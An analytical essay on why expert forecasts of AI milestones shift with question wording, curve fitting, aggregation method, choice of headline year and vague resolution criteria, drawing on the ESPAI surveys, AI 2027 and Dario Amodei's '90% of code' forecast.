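| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For all tasks, the median respondent who filled in years put the 50% point at 20 years. The median respondent who filled in probabilities gave 30% for 20 years and put the 50% point at 40 years. For all occupations, those who filled in years put the 50% point at 70 years, while those who filled in probabilities gave 10% for 50 years.

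The same thing happens with narrower milestones. Asked about the job of retail salesperson, respondents who filled in probabilities gave a median of a 50% chance for 2043. Among those who filled in years, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier for a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues found this pattern in their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. When they converted the 2023 answers about all tasks into probability curves, the curves reached 50% in 17 years for one half of the sample and 34 years for the other. Their headline date of 2047 gives equal weight to both halves.

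The format of a question can determine whether a forecast for 2030 is above or below 10%. In the October 2023 ESPAI survey, some respondents gave the year by which they expected the chance of machines doing all tasks to reach 10%. Their median answer was 2028, which implies a chance above 10% by 2030. Others gave probabilities for set years, and their median for 2033 was 10%, which implies a chance below 10% by 2030. In a direct question about 2030, respondents also give a probability for a set year, so based on these results their answers should be lower than those implied by the year-based format.

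Many surveys have used only one format. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s in which respondents gave only years. Their median dates for human-level AI were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. If the pattern in ESPAI applies here, asking for probabilities would have produced later dates, but we can't know how much later.

One possible cause is that asking for the year of a 90% chance assumes the chance will eventually reach 90%. A sceptic asked for probabilities can write three low numbers, but one asked for years has to invent a very distant date. Some evidently did, because the *mean* answer for a 90% chance of machines doing all tasks was about 457,000 years. The survey from the early 2010s at least had a "never" box. But this assumption can't be the whole explanation, since the two halves also disagree about the 50%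 point for jobs like retail sales, which most respondents seem to expect to be automated within a few decades.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, is another possible explanation. Someone who sees the figures 10, 20 and 50 years may take them as a hint about what counts as soon, medium and late. If so, a question that offers 2030, 2040 and 2050 could produce a different answer for 2030 than a question about the same event that offers 2027, 2028 and 2030. An organizer can easily check for this by giving different years to different respondents.

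### All tasks or all occupations

The 69-year gap comes from the table's two columns. After Grace and colleagues combined both formats, the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037. Portfolio reports 50% dates of 2042 and 2098 in the fourth round, so the gap narrowed only to 56 years.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. The chance of automating all occupations by 2030 should be at least as high as the chance of automating all tasks by then, but respondents put it far lower. Each person answered only one of the two questions, so nobody had to notice the conflict.

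Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as an example of framing effects, but they describe the question about tasks as being about machines that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. ESPAI used a much higher standard, so their description makes the gap look less strange than it is.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This would account for most of the gap only if the people answering about occupations expected wars or other disasters to delay research for decades. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may be forecasting when employers will replace their workers, although the instructions tell them to consider only whether it is feasible.

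The order of the questions could also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, which are in the respondents' own field. The people asked about tasks did not answer these questions first. Full automation of labour arrives only when the last occupation is automated, and someone who has just thought about the hardest one to automate is likely to pick a later date.

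Psychologists call it unpacking when a question mentions the parts of an event as well as the whole. Listing parts that must all happen draws attention to the obstacles and tends to lower the probability people give, while listing parts of which any one is enough draws attention to the possible routes and tends to raise it. Suppose a question asks whether at least one plant will make green hydrogen for under $2 a kilogram by 2030. A respondent who first considers the price of equipment, the price of power and the usual construction delays will probably give a lower number than one who first considers ten countries where such a plant might be built.

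ESPAI's questions about human extinction may show the upward effect. In 2023, some respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Others gave a median of 10% that this will happen because people are unable to control advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause such an outcome. Naming the mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

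In the same questions, some changes of wording made little difference. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%, and a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes also had a median of 5%. Grace concludes that the median stays at or above 5% however the question is worded. That is fair, but a time limit should lower the probability at least a little for anyone who thinks the danger could come later, and here it lowered only the mean, from 16.2% to 14.4%. Similar answers to different questions may reflect a stable belief or a lack of attention to the details.

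Asking about many risks separately can also make the overall risk look too high. If the 18 risks in the MIT study each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The researchers say nobody should read their results this way. They did not ask for the overall chance, and the risks are probably correlated. Some also overlap, so a single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings. Experts asked directly for the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 might well have given a much lower figure, and the difference would have shown how far the separate estimates can be trusted.

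Unpacking is a particular concern for forecasts of general milestones such as AGI by 2030. People may give quite different answers to the same final question depending on whether the survey first takes them through a dozen recent AI achievements or a dozen jobs AI still can't do. Readers therefore need to see the whole questionnaire, which news reports rarely provide. AI Impacts found that the date for all tasks has had far more coverage than the date for all occupations, which is later.

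### Percentages or odds

The largest wording effect comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The institute asked 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample instead filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", and the median fell to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

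The follow-up also showed respondents ten examples of known probabilities before they answered, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. So the low answers could come from the odds format, the examples, or both. A cleaner experiment would vary the two separately. Some people would see the lightning example as 0.0003% and answer in percentages, and others would see only everyday odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a given number on a die.

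Anchoring is a plausible explanation for the answers in both formats. Percentages suggest a range from 1 to 99, while a list that includes lightning strikes makes 1 in a million seem an ordinary answer. Rounding alone doesn't explain the median of 5%, because someone who believes the chance is 1 in 15 million would round to 0%. Even if people avoided zero and chose the smallest whole percentage, the median would be 1%. Many respondents probably had only a feeling that extinction was unlikely, and the format influenced the number they gave.

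The answer in odds isn't necessarily the better one. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format, because readers can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. Respondents can also make an answer ten times smaller by typing one more zero, with little sense of what the zero means. For probabilities under 1%, the paper suggests that frequencies with a fixed denominator, such as 3 in every 10,000, may work better than percentages. It also recommends giving the same number in several formats, so a survey could show respondents their "2%" as "1 in 50" before they confirm it.

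The institute tried the odds format only on the public. In the XPT, where participants used percentages, superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1% and experts gave it 6%. The format presumably has less effect on people who have thought hard about a subject or who work with probabilities every day. But the public's answers changed so much that even a far weaker effect would matter. If the odds format lowered the experts' answer by a factor of only 100, their 6% would become 0.06%.

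Most milestones on lists for 2030 are not nearly that improbable, and it seems very unlikely that anyone's 40% would become 1 in a million in another format. The format could matter a good deal for the least likely milestones, though, where 2% may mean a considered 1 in 50 or merely "I doubt it", and any scoring rule treats the two identically.

Rounding does matter for such unlikely events, even though it can't explain the survey result. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, and several colleagues rounded 764,448 geopolitical forecasts to coarser values and found that this made them less accurate, with the best forecasters losing the most accuracy. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Friedman as saying that precision generally helped most with very small probabilities. A survey about 2030 should therefore let people enter 0.5% or 2%, rather than only multiples of 5% or 10%.

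Respondents' rounding can also exaggerate changes over time. ESPAI's median answer to the general question about extinction doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When most people choose 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

### Is any wording more accurate?

Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether filling in years or filling in probabilities gives better forecasts of AI milestones. The closest thing to evidence is an experiment on other topics. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the ruble. Every participant used two formats. In one, the percentages were fixed and participants filled in values, such as the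 rate they thought the dollar had a 25% chance of ending at or below. In the other, the ranges of values were fixed and participants divided 100% among them.

Fixed percentages measured skill much more consistently than fixed ranges. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with fixed percentages and 0.26 with fixed ranges. Accuracy in the second, third and fourth surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and fifth with fixed percentages, and 17% with fixed ranges. An organizer who wants to find good forecasters therefore has a reason to fix the percentages, as ESPAI does for the half of its sample that fills in years.

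But this is evidence that the format separates good forecasters from bad ones more reliably, not that its answers are closer to the truth. Zhu and colleagues scored the two formats with different rules, so the scores are not comparable. Some participants also found fixed percentages confusing and gave values that went down where they should have gone up, as if they had given cheap hydrogen a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2035. Forecasting an exchange rate a few weeks or months ahead is also very different from forecasting when a technology that has never existed will arrive.

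A better test would score ESPAI's two halves separately on milestones whose outcomes are now known. This became possible in 2026, when the 2016 survey's ten-year forecasts could be checked. Respondents who fill in years tend to give earlier dates, so they will score better when progress is faster than most researchers expected and worse when it is slower. A single decade of AI therefore could not show whether their format improves judgement or only biases answers in the direction that happened to be right. Separating the two would require milestones from slower fields, such as energy.

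## How many answers become one headline date

The best-known result of the 2023 ESPAI is a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047. To get this date, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to the three answers from each of 1,714 researchers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

Before combining the answers, the team removed those in which probabilities fell for later years, because the chance that a milestone has been reached can't fall over time. Across the survey, 196 people had given such answers. Some people wrote a calendar year such as 2033 where the question asked for a number of years, and the team subtracted 2023. A few wrote "never" or "infinity", and the team entered 100 million years. Roughly 860 people filled in years for the question about all tasks, so four such entries would be enough to explain the mean answer of about 457,000 years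 for a 90% chance. The size of the substitute number didn't affect the published dates, because the team averaged probabilities rather than years.

### Fitting a curve to three points

Fitting curves lets researchers average answers given in years with answers given in probabilities. Grace and colleagues used the gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Adjusting them can make the curve pass through two points, but usually not three.

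Suppose someone gives cheap hydrogen a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 100. This person might think the problem is either nearly solved or very hard. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 18 years and is almost at 100% long before year 100. A gamma curve through the last two points gives 40% within 5 years, where the person said 10%. The team's method picks the curve with the smallest total squared gap between stated and fitted probabilities. Fitting 100% instead of 90% at the third point adds only 0.01 to that total, while fitting 40% instead of 10% at the first adds 0.09, so the method fits the first two points and misses the third.

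Adamczewski found the same pattern in real answers in his reanalysis for AI Impacts. Where the fit was poor, the worst error was always at the 10% or 90% point, never at 50%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, so odds of 9 to 1 became about 7,000 to 1. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Yet replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined curve. He isn't sure why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. The distortion would matter more for scoring respondents individually.

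### Combining the curves

For each year, the published curve shows the mean of everyone's probabilities. An analyst could instead take the median, which is the middle answer, or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds for n people, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies all the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

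| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.6% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 0%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.4% | 5% | 0% |

Lowering one answer from 1% to 0.1% barely changes the mean, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds by two thirds. This sensitivity helps if the sceptic who gave the lower figure has good grounds for it, since 1 in 1,000 is a much stronger claim than 1 in 100. If the sceptic is overconfident, the group's forecast becomes overconfident too. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, whatever the others answer.

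So many ESPAI respondents have curves at or very near 0% or 100% that AI Impacts could not apply the geometric mean of odds directly. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers first. When he raised every answer below 10% to 10% and lowered every answer above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean of odds gave about the same result as the ordinary mean. He thinks capping at these levels ignores a lot of information, especially as the survey asked half its respondents about the 10% and 90% levels.

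The choice between mean and median matters most for early dates, when most experts give low probabilities and a minority gives high ones. From the third row of the table, a journalist could report that experts give the milestone an 18% chance, or that the typical expert gives it 5%. Taking medians improved accuracy in the XPT, but only short-horizon questions have resolved there.

Another weakness of averaging, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* mentions in a footnote, is that the average of well-calibrated forecasts is not itself well calibrated. Say two forecasters both start at even odds, find separate pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average is still 80%. If the two had read the same evidence, 80% would be right. The forecasts alone don't show how much evidence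 the forecasters share, so an analyst who adjusts the average has to guess.

Another method combines years instead of probabilities, for example by taking everyone's 50% year. The mean of those years is useless if even one person has written "never". The median works, and gives the same date as the median of the probabilities. The AI Futures Project uses this simpler method in its yearly survey. In the 2025 round, the median of the forecasters' 50% years was 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. That date is one point on a combined curve and doesn't show how wide the individual curves were.

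### From 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski changed two main things in the published analysis. He merged the answers about all tasks with those about all occupations, giving each question equal weight, because the two describe nearly the same event. He also took the median of the curves instead of the mean. The table gives the years in which each version of the curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%, according to AI Impacts. (His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

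| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged curve reaches 80% earlier than either of the others, which an average of the two could not do. This happens because the merged curve uses the median, which is below the mean in the early years, when most people give low probabilities, and above it later, when most are nearly certain but a minority still has doubts. The merged curve is therefore steeper, rising from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for tasks and 792 for occupations. This makes the forecast look more confident, although no respondent has changed an answer.

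The difference is large for 2030. The published curve for tasks gives 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2031, so its figure for 2030 is close to 20%. The merged curve doesn't reach 20% until 2048.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and says he chose it mainly because it gives the same result for years and probabilities. The median can also be unstable. For 2080 and 2100, many of the answers about occupations cluster near 0% or near 100%. If 51 out of 100 people answer near 0% and the rest near 100%, the median is near 0%. If two of those 51 switch to nearly 100%, the median jumps to nearly 100%, while the mean moves by only about two points.

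Merging the two questions can be defended, though a critic could object that 2073 answers a question nobody was asked. Grace and colleagues had already merged the two answer formats, whose dates were 17 years apart. Adamczewski also argues that headlines will use one number whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two lets readers pick the one they like. Still, the 26-year shift from 2047 to 2073 comes only from processing, which is a good reason to treat both dates as rough.

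### Uncertainty and disagreement

If a group gives a milestone an average probability of 50%, every member may be unsure, or half may be certain it will happen and the other half certain it won't. The variance, a standard measure of spread, can separate the two. For a yes-or-no milestone with an average probability m, the total variance is m(1 − m), and it splits exactly into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p,

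where p is each person's probability. The first part measures the uncertainty within each person's forecast, and the second measures the disagreement between people.

| Answers | Average | Uncertainty within people | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half say 20%, half say 80% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Half say 0%, half say 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

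The same split works for quantities, where the total variance is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their expected values. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* applied it to every question on which experts gave a range, and found that each expert's own uncertainty made up 49% of the total and disagreement between experts made up 51%.

One of those questions asked what share of US working hours would be assisted by generative AI. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%, but a quarter of the experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less and another quarter gave 30% or more. Murphy, Rosenberg and their co-authors pooled every expert's full range of forecasts and found a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 22 percentage points for 2030, up from 5.7 points for the end of 2025. Disagreement between experts made up 47% of the 2030 variance,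 which implies a standard deviation of about 15 points between the experts' expected values and about 16 points within the typical expert's own forecast. A headline of "18% by 2030" leaves out both the disagreement and the individual uncertainty. The exact split between them is uncertain because the experts gave only their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the variance depends heavily on how the researchers filled in the rest of each curve.

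A reader can do more about disagreement among experts than about uncertainty they share. If half the experts say 20% and half say 80%, the reader can try to find out which half has the better record or argument. Choosing between experts doesn't help if they all say 50%. But some of the apparent disagreement in ESPAI may come from wording.

Graphs can hide disagreement too. The published ESPAI graph has a narrow band around the average curve. The band shows only sampling error, but a casual reader could take it for the range of expert opinion. If people's probabilities for a given year have a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, the average of 1,714 answers has a standard error of only 0.7 points. Grace and colleagues note that the band became thinner between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, and that opinions had not converged. According to AI Impacts, a band containing 95%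 of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. On the merged curve, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048. Respondents may not realize how far apart they are. When the survey asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date for all tasks, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### The most likely year

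Even one person's forecast can produce several headline dates. Most arrival forecasts are skewed, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail of later years. The headline could be the median, the mode (the most likely year) or the mean (the average of all possible years, weighted by their probabilities). Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster expects a median wait of 12 years for cheap hydrogen, and that the forecast follows a lognormal curve with a spread of 1. The mode is then 2031, the median 2038 and the mean 2046. The chance that cheap hydrogen arrives by the curve's peak in mid-2031 is only 16%, and the chance that it arrives during 2031 is about 5%. The mean is rarely useful for milestones, because even a small chance of "never" makes it infinite.

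Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the mode in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the scenario, gave medians for this milestone. Lifland's was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters had a combined median of 2033.

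The date in AI 2027's title began as Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI. His median was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024 and moved to 2028 two months before publication, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team tried to depict what it thought most likely on the most important points. A story has to take place in some year, and the most likely one is a reasonable choice. But with that year in the title, many readers were bound to take it as a prediction that AGI would probably arrive by then.

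The confusion grew when the team published new forecasts. The Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back the date, but the AI Futures Project says they compared the old mode with a different kind of number. Some used the date that the group's new model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the median of many runs with varying inputs. Those inputs were also Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030, but measuring from the old mode of 2027 overstates the change by a year. A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

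The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that no single year can sum up such a forecast. The version of Kokotajlo's curve that Ord discusses peaks in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary than "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five. That overstates the uncertainty a little, as Ord partly admits, because the curve still gives a 63% chance of arrival during the current or next US presidential term.

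A headline date can also leave out the conditions it depends on. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't would move the date to the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's forecasters said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is possible would therefore expect later dates.

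## What vague resolution criteria do to a forecast

Two people who agree about a technology can still give very different probabilities if the question is vague, because each has to guess what will count as a yes. Suppose a newspaper asks whether green hydrogen will be "cheap" by 2030 without giving resolution criteria. A strict reading requires the typical unsubsidized price to fall below $2 a kilogram, while a loose one requires only that a single plant sell below $2 with a subsidy. Two more invented forecasters, E and F, both give the strict version a 10% chance and the loose version a 60% chance, so if E reads the question strictly and F reads it loosely, E will answer 10% and F will answer 60%.

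### An average over readings

E is 90% sure that whoever settles the question will use the strict reading, and F is 90% sure of the loose one. An honest answer weights the probability under each reading by the chance that the judge will apply it:

stated probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where each p is the chance of a yes under one reading and each w is the chance that this reading decides the outcome. E's answer is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%, and F's is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 60% = 55%. A journalist would describe them as a pessimist and an optimist about hydrogen, when they differ only about the judge.

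If the typical price falls below $2, some plant will be selling below $2, so hydrogen that meets the strict standard also meets the loose one. E and F therefore both see a 10% chance that hydrogen meets both standards, a 40% chance that it meets neither, and a 50% chance that it meets only the loose one. In that last case, the judge's reading of the question determines which forecaster scores better. If the judge reads it strictly and resolves it no, E gets a Brier score of 0.02 and F gets 0.30. If the judge reads it loosely and resolves it yes, E gets 0.72 and F gets 0.20.

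A reader can't tell from a single stated probability what the forecaster would give under each reading. An answer of 35% could come from someone who gives 35% under both readings, from someone with E and F's views who thinks the two readings equally likely, or from someone who also thinks them equally likely but gives 0% under one and 70% under the other. A forecast can also change without any change in the technology. If the newspaper announces that one subsidized plant will count, E should go from 15% to 60%.

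Vagueness also makes good scores harder to get. The forecaster who says 35% because the two readings are equally likely expects a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. If the newspaper had specified the reading, the same person would have said 10% or 60% and expected a score of 0.09 or 0.24, which averages 0.165. The extra 0.06 is the variance between those two probabilities, and the forecaster can't remove it by learning more about hydrogen.

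Most people probably notice only one meaning of a question and answer that. If half the respondents to a survey read the question strictly and half read it loosely, the mean is again 35%, and the field seems split over hydrogen even though everyone agrees.

### "Wide access" in 1964

When a forecast is vaguely worded, judges can disagree about whether it came true on time. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What we now call the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Two judges can therefore score it differently if one has thousands in mind and the other billions.

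Another forecast from 1964 was that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. That could mean a universal vaccine, a single vaccine against several diseases, or ordinary vaccines that reach most people. A third forecast was that there would be "high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

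Anyone with the right statistics can check the forecasts that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 (made in 1980), that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon that year (1977), or that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by then (1972). People were already measuring these quantities when the forecasts were made. The vague forecasts are mostly about things that didn't exist yet and had no unit of measurement. Forecasts of new technology have this problem almost by definition, so their vagueness isn't only due to carelessness.

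Vague wording does no harm when every reasonable reading of a forecast leads to the same verdict. Muehlhauser accepts such forecasts as plainly true or false.

A clearly worded forecast can still be hard to score if the evidence is missing. A government agency that reliably measures something when the forecast is made may no longer do so when the forecast falls due. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers who checked this for Muehlhauser's employer found two sources, but neither had figures for 2000, so the researchers had to guess from the trend. A hydrogen question that depends on one energy agency's cost figures runs a similar risk, since the agency may stop publishing them or change how it accounts for the price of electricity. Question writers can guard against this by naming a backup source at the start.

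### What has to exist for AGI

Current forecasts of AGI use the same three letters for quite different events.

| Forecasters | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | A commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% before 2100; if it arrives by then, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
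| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and several other tests | Median June 2033; middle half from October 2028 to June 2045 |
| Manifold traders | The same as for Metaculus | Expected date 2036 |
| ESPAI respondents, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2042 |

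Metaculus users are answering a question from Anthony (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* In its adversarial Turing test, judges try to expose the machine by asking difficult questions, and can exchange text, images and audio files with it. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page shows that the estimate had moved to September 2032 by March 2026. Manifold's question has the same title and criteria. Its later date does not necessarily mean that its traders are more sceptical, because an expected date is a mean, which in forecasts like these usually falls later than the median.

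One person answering every question in the table should give several different dates. LEAP's standard is stricter than Astral Codex Ten's in most respects, since it covers every occupation instead of 90% of jobs, compares AI with very good professionals and sets a limit on cost. Some of the 16-year gap between 2034 and 2050 must come from these different standards, and some from real differences of opinion. Sarma and colleagues think definitions explain part of the disagreement about AGI but far from all of it, because people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

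Astral Codex Ten shows how much one verb can matter. It defines AGI as AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and separately estimates how long it will then take until AI *does* even half of them, giving a 25% chance of under three years and a 50% chance of under ten. Adding the two medians, which is only roughly legitimate, puts the second milestone in the mid-2040s. A reader who takes "AGI by 2034" to mean that AI will be doing these jobs by then is off by about a decade.

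Even a single publication can contain two definitions. In its account of LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the criteria in the table, but a footnote defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher bar for performance, since the best human is better than the 90th percentile, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. An AI that beats the best people at twenty times their cost would meet the footnote's definition and fail the main one. The footnote is presumably meant as a summary, but a reader who quotes it will be applying LEAP's dates to a different event.

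News reports loosen definitions further. The Observer describes AGI as AI that surpasses human cognitive performance across "a meaningful range of tasks", and reports that the *AI 2027* forecast for its arrival is now between 2029 and 2032. By that description, AGI has arguably arrived already. Sarma and colleagues report that the *AI 2027* group's forecasting model uses a far stricter standard, AI that at least matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

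Forecasting platforms need more specific criteria because someone has to settle each question. For an easier question about "weakly general" AI, Metaculus accepts either a public demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Sarma and colleagues argue that such concrete criteria narrow what is being forecast, so platforms' dates are probably too early for AGI in the broader sense.

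The argument is plausible, but it doesn't hold for every question. Requiring one system to pass a list of tests can also delay a positive resolution. An AI might take over most office work and still fail an adversarial Turing test, if only because its makers never trained it to pass for a human. Some forecasters may also answer the question's title without studying the rules, so the platform's date may combine different interpretations.

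### Ninety percent of the code

The clearest recent case is a forecast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of programming that "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code.

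Amodei gave a precise number, 90%, and a deadline of September 2025 at the latest, but he didn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as code. His introductory words, "what we are finding", suggest Anthropic's own experience, while "the world" suggests everybody. That same week, Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption changed his "may" about the following year to "will".

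Seven months after the forecast, the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to determine whether it had come true. The table lists the estimates from its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* alongside later figures. "Merged" code is code that programmers have accepted into a shared codebase.

| Whose code, and which code | Share written by AI | Right by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
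| Some Anthropic teams, merged code | About 90% in October 2025 | Probably |
| All of Anthropic, any useful code, including scripts run once | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Unclear |
| All of Anthropic, merged code | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | No |
| Professional developers worldwide | About 47% in mid-2026 | No |

Whether the forecast came true depends in large part on whose code it covers. Fortune (2026) judged in January 2026 that it was largely true of Anthropic but not of code overall, since the share in most other businesses was about 20% to 40%. Even for Anthropic alone, the forecast holds only if the judge also counts throwaway scripts or allows several extra months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, lists it as missed.

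Anthropic's leaders repeatedly read the forecast generously. In October 2025, Amodei said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. Asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. In January 2026, the head of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). In February, The Indian Express' *‘Claude writing Claude’* quoted Anthropic's product chief as saying "effectively 100%".

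Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026 to the company's Claude models, which is lower than the leaders' estimates of 90% or more. According to a footnote, those estimates include scripts and experimental code, and the 80% is conservative because the company can't trace every line and some of the rest is code that other software generated automatically. Both figures may well be right, so the choice of what to count can matter a lot even within one company.

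Nobody measures the share for the whole industry. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they said that AI agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced in the previous month, and only about 22% of them put the share above 80%. (The averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%, because the survey used broad answer ranges, so the 47% is approximate.)

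Other estimates measure AI-written code differently. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites another survey, whose respondents estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), trained software to recognize AI-written Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) gives their estimate for American contributors as 29% to 30% by the end of 2024. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, lists company figures from 20% to 30% at Microsoft to 90% at Anthropic, and warns that some refer to new code, some to shipped code and some to code written with AI assistance. None of the industry-wide estimates is close to 90%, so if the forecast was about the whole industry, it failed by all of these measures.

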